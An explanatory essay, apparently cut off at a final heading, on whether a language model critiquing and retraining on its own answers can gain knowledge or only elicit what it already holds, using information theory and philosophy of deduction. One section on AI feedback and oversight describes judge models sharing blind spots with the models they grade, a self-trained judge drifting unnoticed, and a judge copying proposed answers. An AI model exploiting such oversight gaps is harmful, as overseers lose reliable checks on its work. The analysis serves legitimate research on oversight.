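# Whether unaided self-critique can add knowledge to a language model or only elicit what it already has

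## What is unaided self-critique, and what would it mean for it to add knowledge?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how to continue text. In unaided self-critique, such a model judges and revises its own answer without tools, reference documents, human opinions or other models. The model may do this in a few extra steps before the user sees anything, or its developers may collect its judgments and train it on them. The method is attractive mostly because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a model that could judge its own work would need fewer of them. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with.

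Any reply has to start from what an answer is for a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q*:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

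For each question, a language model assigns a probability to every string it could write. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model in the same way, as a probability distribution over text. Sampling an answer means drawing once from that distribution, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus and the answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which also counted as correct, 0.012. The full name "Volvo Buses" had a probability close to zero and never came up in 1,000 samples.

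### One loop, and the training version

The usual self-critique loop has three prompts. In the form that Huang, Chen and colleagues tested, the model answers the question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again with the feedback in its context. The review prompt can be quite neutral, and one of theirs ends, "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find."

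Gemma's first answer to the Volvo question is probably "BMW". A good critique would point out that the B58 here is a Volvo bus, and the revision would then read "Volvo". But Gemma might not write that critique. Gekhman and colleagues also showed the model each candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "True". The probability was 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.926 for "Volvo". A critic with those probabilities would accept the wrong answer about nineteen times in twenty, and would be slightly more likely to object to the right one.

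*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of the training version. Under different instructions, the same model acts as a generator, which proposes several solutions to each question, and a verifier, which labels each solution correct or incorrect. Because a single label is noisy, the verifier judges each solution many times. With ten verdicts and a threshold of 0.8, for instance, a solution with eight or more "correct" votes counts as good, one with two or fewer counts as bad, and the rest are discarded. A good and a bad solution to the same question form a pair. A training method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's parameters to make the good solution more likely relative to the bad one, while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. In a richer variant, the generator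 revises its solution in response to the verifier's objection, and a pair forms whenever the verifier rejects an attempt and accepts the revision. No one checks at any point whether the "good" solution is right.

### What counts as unaided

Self-critique is unaided only if it uses no external signal, meaning anything from outside the model that bears on which answers are right. A calculator's result is an external signal because it does not come from the model's parameters. So are the results of a test suite that runs the model's code, a page from a web search, and a human label. A second model's output also counts, since that model may be right where the first is wrong. A closed loop is a critique or training loop with no external signals, so every judgement in it comes from the model itself.

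Researchers mostly agree on what counts as unaided self-critique. Huang, Chen and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction and count humans, other models and tools as external. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, excludes correction by a different model because it cannot show whether a model improves its own responses.

A model is still unaided when it uses extra computing time, for example to work through a long multiplication in its own text or to sample a thousand answers and count them.

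Leaks of outside information are easy to miss, though. Huang, Chen and colleagues traced the gains in some earlier studies to the use of correct labels to decide when to stop the loop, which meant that right answers were kept and only wrong ones were revised. The gains vanished without the labels. In another study, the critique prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt did, and a single pass with the fuller description did better than the critique.

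A method called "self-improvement" is not necessarily unaided. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models inside it. The paper describes its system as a closed-loop lifecycle, but the loop is closed only in the sense that it runs by itself.

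A judge that stays frozen while the model trains is a harder case. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) counts a variable as external if it influences which outputs the loop keeps and is not fully determined by the model's current output distribution, and it includes frozen judges as an example. A judge that is a different model is plainly outside help. But the judge could also be a copy of the base model saved before self-training began. Such a copy may keep later versions from drifting, but it holds nothing that the base model did not, so the loop is still closed relative to the base model.

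### The argument that nothing new gets in

The argument against self-critique as a source of knowledge is that the model writes its critique with the same parameters and the same question it had when it wrote its first answer, so the critique adds no new information about the world. On this view, critique can only shift probability from answers the model scores low to answers it scores high. This improves accuracy when the model scores the right answer highest, but when it scores a wrong answer highest, critique makes it more confident in that answer.

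Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-improvement cannot create information that is not already in the model. They tie this to the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its information about the source it came from. But they argue that self-improvement can still be useful, because models may contain knowledge that is hard to get at, and extracting it takes computation, not new data. They call this extraction sharpening, meaning a shift of probability toward high-scoring answers. This leaves a lot of room for self-improvement, though how much depends on what it means for a model to already have an answer.

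### Four ways to have an answer

A model may have an answer in the sense that it encodes it, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it learned from, whether or not it can answer questions about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests for this by cutting a Wikipedia passage off just before a name and checking whether the model fills the name in. For example, a model may fill in "the Boardwalk" as the club where Oasis played its first gig when completing an article about the band, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

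A model recognises an answer if it accepts that answer when shown it and rejects plausible alternatives. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts, for example that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They found that for part of training, models could reliably judge whether a proposed answer was correct but could not produce the answer themselves. Accepting the right answer is not enough to show recognition. Gemma put 0.980 on "True" for "Volvo Buses", but it put the same probability on "True" for the alternative "BMW Group".

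An answer may also appear among repeated samples. "Volvo", which has a probability of 0.012, comes up about once in eighty draws and has a roughly 70 percent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred. A claim that a model has an answer in this sense should state the number of samples and compare the result with chance, because a program that names days of the year at random will produce a given person's birthday about once in 365 draws without any information about that person.

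A model may also state the answer on its first try, which is what users see and what most tests count. For example, if it says New York when asked where the Empire State Building is, there is nothing for self-critique to add.

It is tempting to read these as rungs of a ladder, but they come apart in both directions. A lucky guess gives a stated answer with nothing encoded behind it. Going the other way, Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a small classifier, reading the model's internal states, ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though 1,000 samples never contained it. (The classifier had learned from answers that the researchers marked right or wrong against a reference, so a loop that relied on it would not be unaided.)

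Critique elicits knowledge when it gets the model to state an answer that the model already encoded, recognised, or occasionally sampled. It would add knowledge if the model came to state, other than by luck, an answer that it had not previously encoded, recognised, or sampled.

### Facts it never saw, facts it cannot recall, and conclusions

Whether that can happen depends heavily on the question, because some facts were never in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", in day-month format, but the true date is in autumn. If a birthday is absent from the training data, the model has no basis for ranking one date above another, and a critique can at most replace a guess with an admission of ignorance, which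 is useful but does not supply the date. Models also struggle with facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Other facts are in the parameters but do not come out when someone asks. Calderon and colleagues call these "lost keys". In their test of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent, yet could not recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts without first writing out some intermediate thinking. This thinking involves no outside help, so a closed loop can find some stored facts that direct questions miss.

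Other conclusions follow from what the question gives. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The error wasn't due to a missing fact, since the question contains the word. Qi and colleagues use knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says of himself and B, "At least one of us is a knave." If A were a knave, the statement would be true, but knaves always lie. So A is a knight, the statement is true, and B must be the knave. The rules and A's statement are enough to determine this, so the result need not appear in any training text.

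When critique takes a model from the wrong solution of such a puzzle to the right one, in one respect the model gains no knowledge, because the puzzle already determined its solution. But the model may have gone from having the answer in none of the four ways to stating it with good reason. The argument above is weakest for questions of this kind, though it seems conclusive for a birthday that the model never saw.

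### Why it bears on AI feedback and oversight

Developers use models to label training data and to check the work of other models, but a critic cannot report blind spots it shares with the author. A judge that classifies the B58 as a BMW engine will accept the answer "BMW" however many times it is asked to check.

The same problem can arise when the judge is a different model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared nine judges with the models they graded. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers, including mistakes, resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers correct for a much smaller model in its own family and 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 percent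 to 41 percent. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a second model may be a less independent check than it appears.

Self-critique can still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated, with 150 planted errors among them. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7 percent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. The errors were also planted, and a model presumably has more trouble finding mistakes it made because it believed them.

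According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error presented as someone else's text but missed errors in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested. The models had the knowledge to catch these errors, so missing them was a failure of elicitation.

A judge's errors can compound when it is trained on its own outputs. Li and colleagues trained a judge over several rounds on its earlier outputs, leaving it to infer what users had wanted without any outside standard. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it reviewed stayed the same. Each round's critiques looked plausible on their own, and only a comparison across rounds showed the drift.

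## What does information theory rule out?

The argument that nothing new gets into a closed loop can be stated exactly, and the exact version rules out less than the informal one seems to. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another.

The measure starts from entropy, written H(X), which is the amount of uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A birthday has about 8.5 bits if all 365 days are equally likely, since log₂ 365 is about 8.5. When someone who is wondering about X learns Y, some uncertainty usually remains, written H(X | Y). The mutual information is the part that went away:

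I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Tulsiani (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that mutual information is never negative and that Y reveals exactly as much about X as X reveals about Y. A conditional version, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already has Z.

The data processing inequality applies to a chain X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. For example, X could be a person's birthday, Y a smudged copy of the birth certificate, and Z the date a clerk types after looking at the copy. If the clerk has only the copy to go on, then even with guessing or coin tosses, the typed date can't carry more information about the birthday than the copy does, so I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

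The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, what Y and Z together reveal about X equals what one of them reveals plus what the other adds, and the order doesn't matter:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

Here X is the birthday, Y is the smudged copy, and Z is what the clerk typed from it. Someone who already has the smudged copy learns nothing more about the birthday from the typed version, so I(X; Z | Y) = 0. Therefore I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). The subtracted term is the information about the birthday that the clerk lost. It cannot be negative, so the typed version cannot contain more information about the birthday than the smudged copy.

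### A model that trains on its own output

Li and colleagues, who trained the drifting judge, apply this to self-training. Let X be whatever determines which answers are right, Z the model's parameters, D the data that the model generates, and Z_next the parameters after training on D. If nothing else enters, these form a chain, X → Z → D → Z_next, and so

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z)

The same holds for every later round. It also holds for critique without training: put the written critique in place of D and the revised answer in place of Z_next, and the revised answer cannot carry more information about X than the parameters do. (The question sits in the context throughout, so every quantity here is conditional on it.)

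Random sampling does not get around this limit, even though a thousand samples contain things that a single answer does not. Let R be all the random numbers that the software draws. Then I(X; Z, R) = I(X; Z) + I(X; R | Z), and the last term is zero because the random numbers have no connection with X. A thousand guesses at a stranger's birthday will probably include the right date, but nothing in the loop shows which date is right.

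Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyze the ideal case, in which a successor model trains on unlimited samples from its predecessor. If the predecessor's distribution is Q and the successor's is R, the average training loss is the entropy of Q plus a penalty for any difference between R and Q. The penalty is zero only when R = Q, so perfect self-imitation reproduces the same model. To improve the model, a loop must do something besides imitate, such as prefer some samples over others.

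Now let an external signal S into the loop, for instance the results of running the model's code. The next model depends on Z and S together, and the chain rule gives

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z, S) = I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The extra term is what S reveals about X to someone who already knows everything in the parameters. It is zero for a signal that only repeats what the model holds. Even a large value only raises the ceiling, and training may not reach it. If a program has even odds of being correct, a test suite that never errs provides one bit about whether it is correct. *DIANOIA* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating language models, includes a proof that a written verdict with some wrong acceptances and some wrong rejections always provides less. With an error rate of 20 percent in each direction, the verdict provides 0.28 bits.

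Zenil and colleagues tested the difference on a small scale. They gave a learning program the first eight digits of each of 48 binary sequences, too few to determine the hidden rule that generated the sequence. The program then added one digit at a time to its evidence over 14 rounds. When its current best rule supplied the new digits, its accuracy on the next stretch of the sequence ended at 53.8 percent, about where it had begun. Accuracy reached 99.0 percent when the true rule supplied a digit at a random position each round, and 100 percent when the program could request the digit it was least sure of. The program's rule fitted its accepted evidence perfectly in all three conditions, so a perfect fit could not show whether the program was learning. The learner searched over short programs and had no stored knowledge to elicit, which makes this the least favourable case for self-training.

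### One trace or three

Suppose X is a yes/no fact with even odds, and the model's parameters hold one trace of it, left by a passage in the training text. Across many such facts, such traces are right 80 percent of the time. Consulting the trace reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the trace carries 0.28 bits.

Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, converts this into a limit on accuracy. For a yes/no question, the entropy of any guess's error rate must be at least the remaining uncertainty, here 0.72 bits, so the error rate must be at least 20 percent. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a more direct version: the best possible classifier working from processed data never beats the best possible classifier working from the original. So no critique that consults only this trace can exceed 80 percent accuracy,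 however long it runs. Critique can easily lower accuracy, too. A critic that reverses one answer in ten at random reduces accuracy to 74 percent and the information in the answer to 0.17 bits.

Now give the model three traces, from three independent passages, each right 80 percent of the time. Its first answer uses one of them and is right 80 percent of the time. During the critique it consults the other two and goes with the majority, which is right with probability

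0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Accuracy has risen by almost ten points without any outside information. The parameters hold 0.59 bits about X both before and after the critique. Accuracy cannot exceed 89.6 percent, because no rule for combining three independent, equally reliable traces does better than a majority vote. If all three passages copied the same article, they would amount to one trace, and the majority would be right 80 percent of the time.

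The increase from 0.28 bits about X in the first answer to 0.52 in the revised one does not violate the theorem, because the critic has the parameters as well as the first answer. The limit is therefore the 0.59 bits the parameters contain. If the critic had only the first answer to work from, the revised answer could not exceed 0.28 bits. The informal argument often goes wrong by treating the first answer as if it were everything the model had.

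Taking the majority verdict also loses information about X. All three traces agree 52 percent of the time, and the majority is then right 98.5 percent of the time. When they split, it is right only 80 percent of the time. A bare yes or no doesn't show whether the traces agreed, so the information drops from 0.59 bits to 0.52. If the model trains on its own majority verdicts until it retains nothing else, it holds less information about X than before, even though the accuracy of its first answers rises from 80 percent to 89.6 percent.

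Li and colleagues argue that sampling error and imperfect training cause a closed loop to lose some information in practice, so its performance degrades over the rounds. But the inequality does not imply that performance falls when information is lost. A model with unused traces of a fact can lose information and still improve, at least until it has used those traces. Li and colleagues describe their criterion as mostly a formal statement of something intuitive, and they do not offer it as a way to predict how much a given loop will gain. It could hardly be used that way, since there is no known way to count the traces of a fact in a real model.

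### Whether a frozen judge counts as outside information

A frozen judge with different training data may hold traces that the model lacks, but a frozen copy of the base model cannot. Call the base model Z₀ and a later version Zₜ. If the loop between them was closed, everything in Zₜ came from Z₀ and random numbers, so the two together reveal no more than Z₀ alone:

I(X; Zₜ, Z₀) = I(X; Z₀)

A frozen copy can therefore restore only what later versions lost. If careless revision has reduced a model from 0.28 bits to 0.17, the copy can bring it back to 0.28. Li and colleagues list frozen judges as external without making an exception for copies, but their formal definition agrees with this limit. It counts a loop as open when the signal carries information about X beyond the training data, and a copy of the base model learned everything it holds from that data.

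A frozen copy can still improve accuracy a good deal. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on maths questions without answers. The model wrote several solutions to each question, and each solution was rewarded according to how many of the others reached the same answer. A frozen copy of the starting model then adjusted that reward up or down. Accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of maths problems with pictures, rose from 25.0 to 30.9 percent. The agreement reward alone raised it only to 25.2 percent and the frozen copy's scores alone to 27.3, so the two probably drew on different information the model already had, much as the second and third traces do.

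Wu and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the correct answers. The starting model averaged 34.6 percent across five benchmarks. With one set of training questions, their method reached 37.9 percent without the answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 37.7 percent with them. With two other sets, training with the answers scored 0.5 and 0.7 points higher. The answers contained outside information, but in these runs the model made most of its gain without them.

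As evidence that a fixed judge keeps a loop open, Li and colleagues cite a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in March 2026. One Claude agent built web applications and another evaluated them. The evaluator opened each application in a browser and clicked through it, so it was reporting what the software actually did. It graded against criteria that an engineer had written, with scored examples to match the engineer's taste. The engineer also read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. All of this information came from outside the model, and would have done so even if the evaluator had changed every day. Holding a judge fixed can keep its standards stable, but it doesn't give the judge new information.

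Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, derive a similar limit without using mutual information. They describe what a model can learn as a set of patterns, ordered from easy to hard, and argue that a model's own samples contain no patterns that it doesn't already represent. They also argue that a scoring model trained once and then frozen can speed up learning only over a limited range. They conclude that self-generated data can improve fluency and calibration but cannot expand capability. If capability includes getting more answers right, the three-trace model is a counterexample, since it improves without gaining any new pattern.

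### Questions, prompts and written principles

Closed loops still receive some text from people, and it is worth asking how much of it bears on which answers are right.

Wu and colleagues gave their model new questions during training, with the answers removed, and unlabelled examples like these can carry information. If two categories form separate clouds of points on a page, the points alone show where the clouds lie, and a few labels then settle which is which. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove that a language model's architecture can use this information. In their setting, the prompt holds a few labelled examples and a block of unlabelled ones, and a model that reasons in steps can use both to classify more accurately. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that a one-layer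 model makes no use of the unlabelled examples, while deeper models can come close to the best possible accuracy.

Ordinary questions reveal facts too. "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" contains the maker's name. A model that trains on thousands of human questions could learn a fair amount this way, although a plain yes/no question reveals little about its own answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) removes even this source of information by having the model write its own questions. In a single round of critique, the question adds nothing new because the model already had it when it wrote its first answer.

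A critique prompt such as "Review the answer carefully" is the same text whichever answer is right, so it carries no information about any particular answer. It can still greatly change the outcome. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, judged answers to grade-school maths problems. It accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own final answer first, with the proposed answer still in view.

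The new instruction contained no arithmetic. Zhou's explanation is that the judge had been copying the proposed answer. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It therefore accepts wrong answers no more often than it fails to solve the problem, which here was about 7 percent of the time. The judge had accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, so the proposed answer must have been leaking into its supposedly separate solution. Zhou calculates the leak at 1.2 bits or more. Having the judge commit to its own answer first prevented the leak and let the model use an ability it already had. Zhou's guarantee depends on how often the model can solve the problem, so it offers little protection on problems the model mostly gets wrong.

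A developer who chooses the prompt by checking results against correct answers adds a small amount of information. Picking the best of 1,024 prompts conveys at most 10 bits over the entire test, enough to record the answers to ten yes/no questions. If accuracy then rises across hundreds of questions, the prompt must have selected a better procedure, because 10 bits cannot encode that many answers. A long prompt that explains the task or states facts about it can add far more information, so comparing its results with a first answer given without that prompt is unfair.

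Written principles are harder to classify. Constitutional AI, a 2022 training method from Anthropic, had a model criticise and revise its outputs against a list of principles written by people. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces later methods of self-critique back to it, and Li and colleagues count such principles as an external signal. Whether they are right depends on X. If X is how the developers want the model to respond to a dangerous request, the principles are outside information, because the training text contains many conflicting views and cannot show which one the developers hold. If X is a birthday or the sum of two numbers, a principle such as "prefer the more accurate answer" adds nothing, and the survey states that internal feedback cannot identify information the model is missing.

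When quality is a matter of taste, a few words can have a large effect on a model's output. An Anthropic engineer working on web designs found that a line in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs toward one particular look. Even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the first drafts were better than those from a model with no criteria.

### What the inequality leaves open

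Engineers routinely clean up images before a program classifies them. By the data processing inequality, this cannot add information, but it can still improve classification. Turgeman and Tirer proved this for a simple classifier that learns the centres of two clouds of points from labelled examples and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited examples, it becomes the best possible classifier, and no processing can improve it. With any finite number split equally between the clouds, some processing step lowers its error, to a close approximation when the data have many dimensions. The step discards directions in which the points vary but the two clouds do not differ. This helps because a classifier trained on limited examples otherwise uses some of them on directions that an ideal classifier would ignore.

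The inequality sets the same upper limit on every method that works from the same evidence, so, as Zenil and colleagues point out, it can't help choose between them. It bounds how much information about X a model has, but doesn't measure how well the model uses that information. A separate quantity, usable information, measures how much a reader with limited computing power can extract, and computation can increase it.

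If a birthday appeared nowhere in the training text, and nothing else in the text hints at it, the model needs 8.5 bits to identify the date and has no information about it. No closed loop can then do better than chance, which is one right date in 365 on average. The wording of a knights-and-knaves puzzle, by contrast, determines its solution, so once the question is given there is no uncertainty about X left to measure. The mutual information is zero both before and after the model thinks, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 whether or not the model solves the puzzle.

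## Can computation alone give a model knowledge it lacked?

Mutual information measures what evidence would reveal to a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader would know the solution to any knights-and-knaves puzzle as soon as it had the text, and every theorem that follows from a set of axioms as soon as it had the axioms. Standard logics of knowledge similarly idealise people as knowing everything that follows from what they know, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) discusses as logical omniscience. People and language models fall far short of this, so a measure of what they gain by thinking has to account for their limits.

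### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the set V of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to apply. Each rule f looks at some evidence Y and returns a probability for every possible value of X, the thing the reader wants to know. A rule pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for one quarter. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves:

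H_V(X | Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[Y](X)

Usable information is how much the evidence lowers that penalty, where H_V(X) is the lowest penalty without any evidence:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. The two can differ when V is smaller, and the standard example is encrypted text. Say half of a pile of reviews are positive and half negative, and a reader who can see the text gives the right label a probability of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The reader's average penalty is 0.47 bits, against 1 bit for a reader without the text, so the text holds 0.53 usable bits. If the reviews are encrypted, a reader who cannot break the code can only give each label a probability of 0.5, and the usable information drops to zero. The mutual information stays the same, because a reader with unlimited computing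 power could undo the encryption. Decrypting the text therefore creates usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, though the theorem still holds because it concerns only mutual information.

A reader whose rules already included decryption would gain nothing from having someone else do it. For a language model, V could be the answers it can give immediately, and the processing could be the intermediate steps it writes before answering. The same parameters produce both. Each token the model writes gives it another round of computation, and the final answer can use the steps already written.

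However, the definition assumes the best rule in V without accounting for how it is found. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) estimates the quantity by training a model on labelled examples twice, once with the inputs and once without them. A high value means a model of that kind can learn to infer the answer from the evidence if it has labels. An unaided model has no labels, so it may never find the rule.

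### Searching under a budget

Zenil and colleagues make a similar point with a search example. One of 1,024 closed boxes holds a coin. The boxes' contents determine where the coin is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who may open only 512 boxes finds the coin half the time and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise, they learn only that it is in one of the other 512 boxes, which is 1 bit. The average is 5.5 bits. Opening more boxes brings the average closer to 10 bits, although the boxes' contents stay the same.

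Their general version, accessible information, is the most information about the unknown that any procedure within a budget *b* can extract from the evidence. It never decreases as the budget grows or exceeds the mutual information between the evidence and the unknown. The procedure must return an answer of the required kind, such as a position, because otherwise it could return the evidence unchanged and count as having extracted everything.

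But a bigger budget helps the searcher only because a coin is easy to recognise. Zenil and colleagues argue that a model training on its own output likewise needs a criterion of improvement other than matching itself. If one model family supplies the proposals, the targets and the verdicts, a rising score may mean only that its outputs have become more consistent with one another. Without any criterion, repetition does harm. Suppose each generation adopts the answer frequencies in 100 samples from the previous one. The chance that two randomly drawn answers differ then shrinks by 1 percent per round on average, so half of the diversity is gone after 69 rounds. Eventually only one answer remains, and which one is a matter of chance.

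Chess programs avoid this even though they generate all of their own games, because the rules determine who won. Zenil and colleagues treat formal proof in the same way, since a proof checker can reject a bad step however confident the model is. They conclude that both loops are open, meaning that something comes in from outside the model. But the rules of chess fit on a page that any large model has read, so it is less clear what has come in from outside.

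### A puzzle worked through

A knights-and-knaves puzzle includes its own rules. Two islanders, A and B, are each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A says, "B is a knight." B says, "A and I are of different kinds."

If B is a knight, B's statement is true, so the two differ and A is a knave. If B is a knave, B's statement is false, so the two are of the same kind and A is again a knave. A is therefore a knave in either case, so A's statement is false, which makes B a knave too.

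Anyone who doubts this can go through all four possibilities:

| A | B | "B is a knight" (A) | "We are of different kinds" (B) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | true | false, but B is a knight | no |
| knight | knave | false, but A is a knight | true, but B is a knave | no |
| knave | knight | true, but A is a knave | true | no |
| knave | knave | false | false | yes |

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define usable information for a single question, as the amount by which the question's text raises the log-probability of the right answer. A model that cannot do the reasoning in one step might give each of the four rows a probability of one quarter with or without the statements, so the text gives it no usable information. If the model writes down that A is a knave whatever B is, and then that B must be a knave too, the probability of the right row rises to nearly 1, and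 the text gives it about 2 bits.

The model started with a blind guess among four rows and reached an answer it can give a reason for, without receiving any information beyond the original question.

The puzzle also provides the criterion that Zenil and colleagues ask for, because a row fails if it breaks the rules in the question, whatever probability the model assigns to it. But the model has to apply the rules itself, and it can misapply them. The table's size is another obstacle, since thirty islanders give more than a billion rows.

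### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers faced the same difficulty long before language models. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) describes the received view that a sentence carries information by ruling out possibilities. "It will rain and be windy tomorrow" rules out three of the four combinations of rain and wind, "it will rain" rules out two, and "it will rain or it won't" rules out none. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that its premises already rule out. So on this view deduction never adds information, and every mathematical theorem is as uninformative as "it will rain or it won't".

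The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction in 1973. People obviously learn things from deduction, he argued, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?" D'Agostino and Floridi review the classic replies and add one of their own in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009).

Carl Hempel replied that a theorem is new only psychologically, because people notice through the proof what they were already committed to. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who worked out the possibilities account in the early 1950s, also put the matter aside as "psychological information". Calling the gain psychological doesn't explain it. A computer that finds a proof after a week of searching gains something it lacked, and that gain isn't psychological.

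Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the trouble lay in the notation. In a good enough notation, he believed, we could see by inspection that the conclusion follows, as the table above makes the solution visible. This works for two islanders, but D'Agostino and Floridi object that in larger cases, writing out the table is itself the hard part. A 1971 theorem of Stephen Cook implies that a fast general method for testing whether a formula is always true would also give fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems, and few people expect such a method to exist. Once the logic includes "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can decide every case.

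Hintikka distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information is information as the received view defines it, and deduction never increases it. Surface information can always be calculated by a person, and it grows when an argument brings in new individuals, as a geometry proof does when it adds a point. But most deductions still add no surface information. These include all reasoning that uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if", so the islanders' puzzle would count as uninformative on Hintikka's measure.

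To solve the puzzle, one supposes first that B is a knight and then that B is a knave, neither of which is given in the puzzle. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information. Their example is the inference from "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R" to R, and the step about A has the same form. They build a basic logic without suppositions, in which a computer can check every inference in time that grows with the square of the problem's size. Then they allow suppositions inside suppositions, one level at a time. Each level is still manageable but takes more computation than the one before, and only all the levels together give ordinary logic. On their account, an inference is informative to the degree that it needs these suppositions. D'Agostino takes this as a partial defence of Kant, who held that some truths extend knowledge without depending on experience.

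*Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (2026), a paper on compression, measures effort more simply, as the number of rounds of rule application needed to derive a statement from a given set of statements. It distinguishes what a reader can eventually derive from what the reader can derive within a fixed number of rounds.

Answers that count effort seem right for language models, because they allow that a model may lack a solution even when the text determines it. Their drawback is that whether a model lacked the knowledge then depends on how much effort it is allowed, so a critic can always say that it would have found the solution with a little more time. D'Agostino and Floridi's argument leaves open the empirical question of whether a puzzle's depth, in their sense, predicts how often language models fail on it.

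### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

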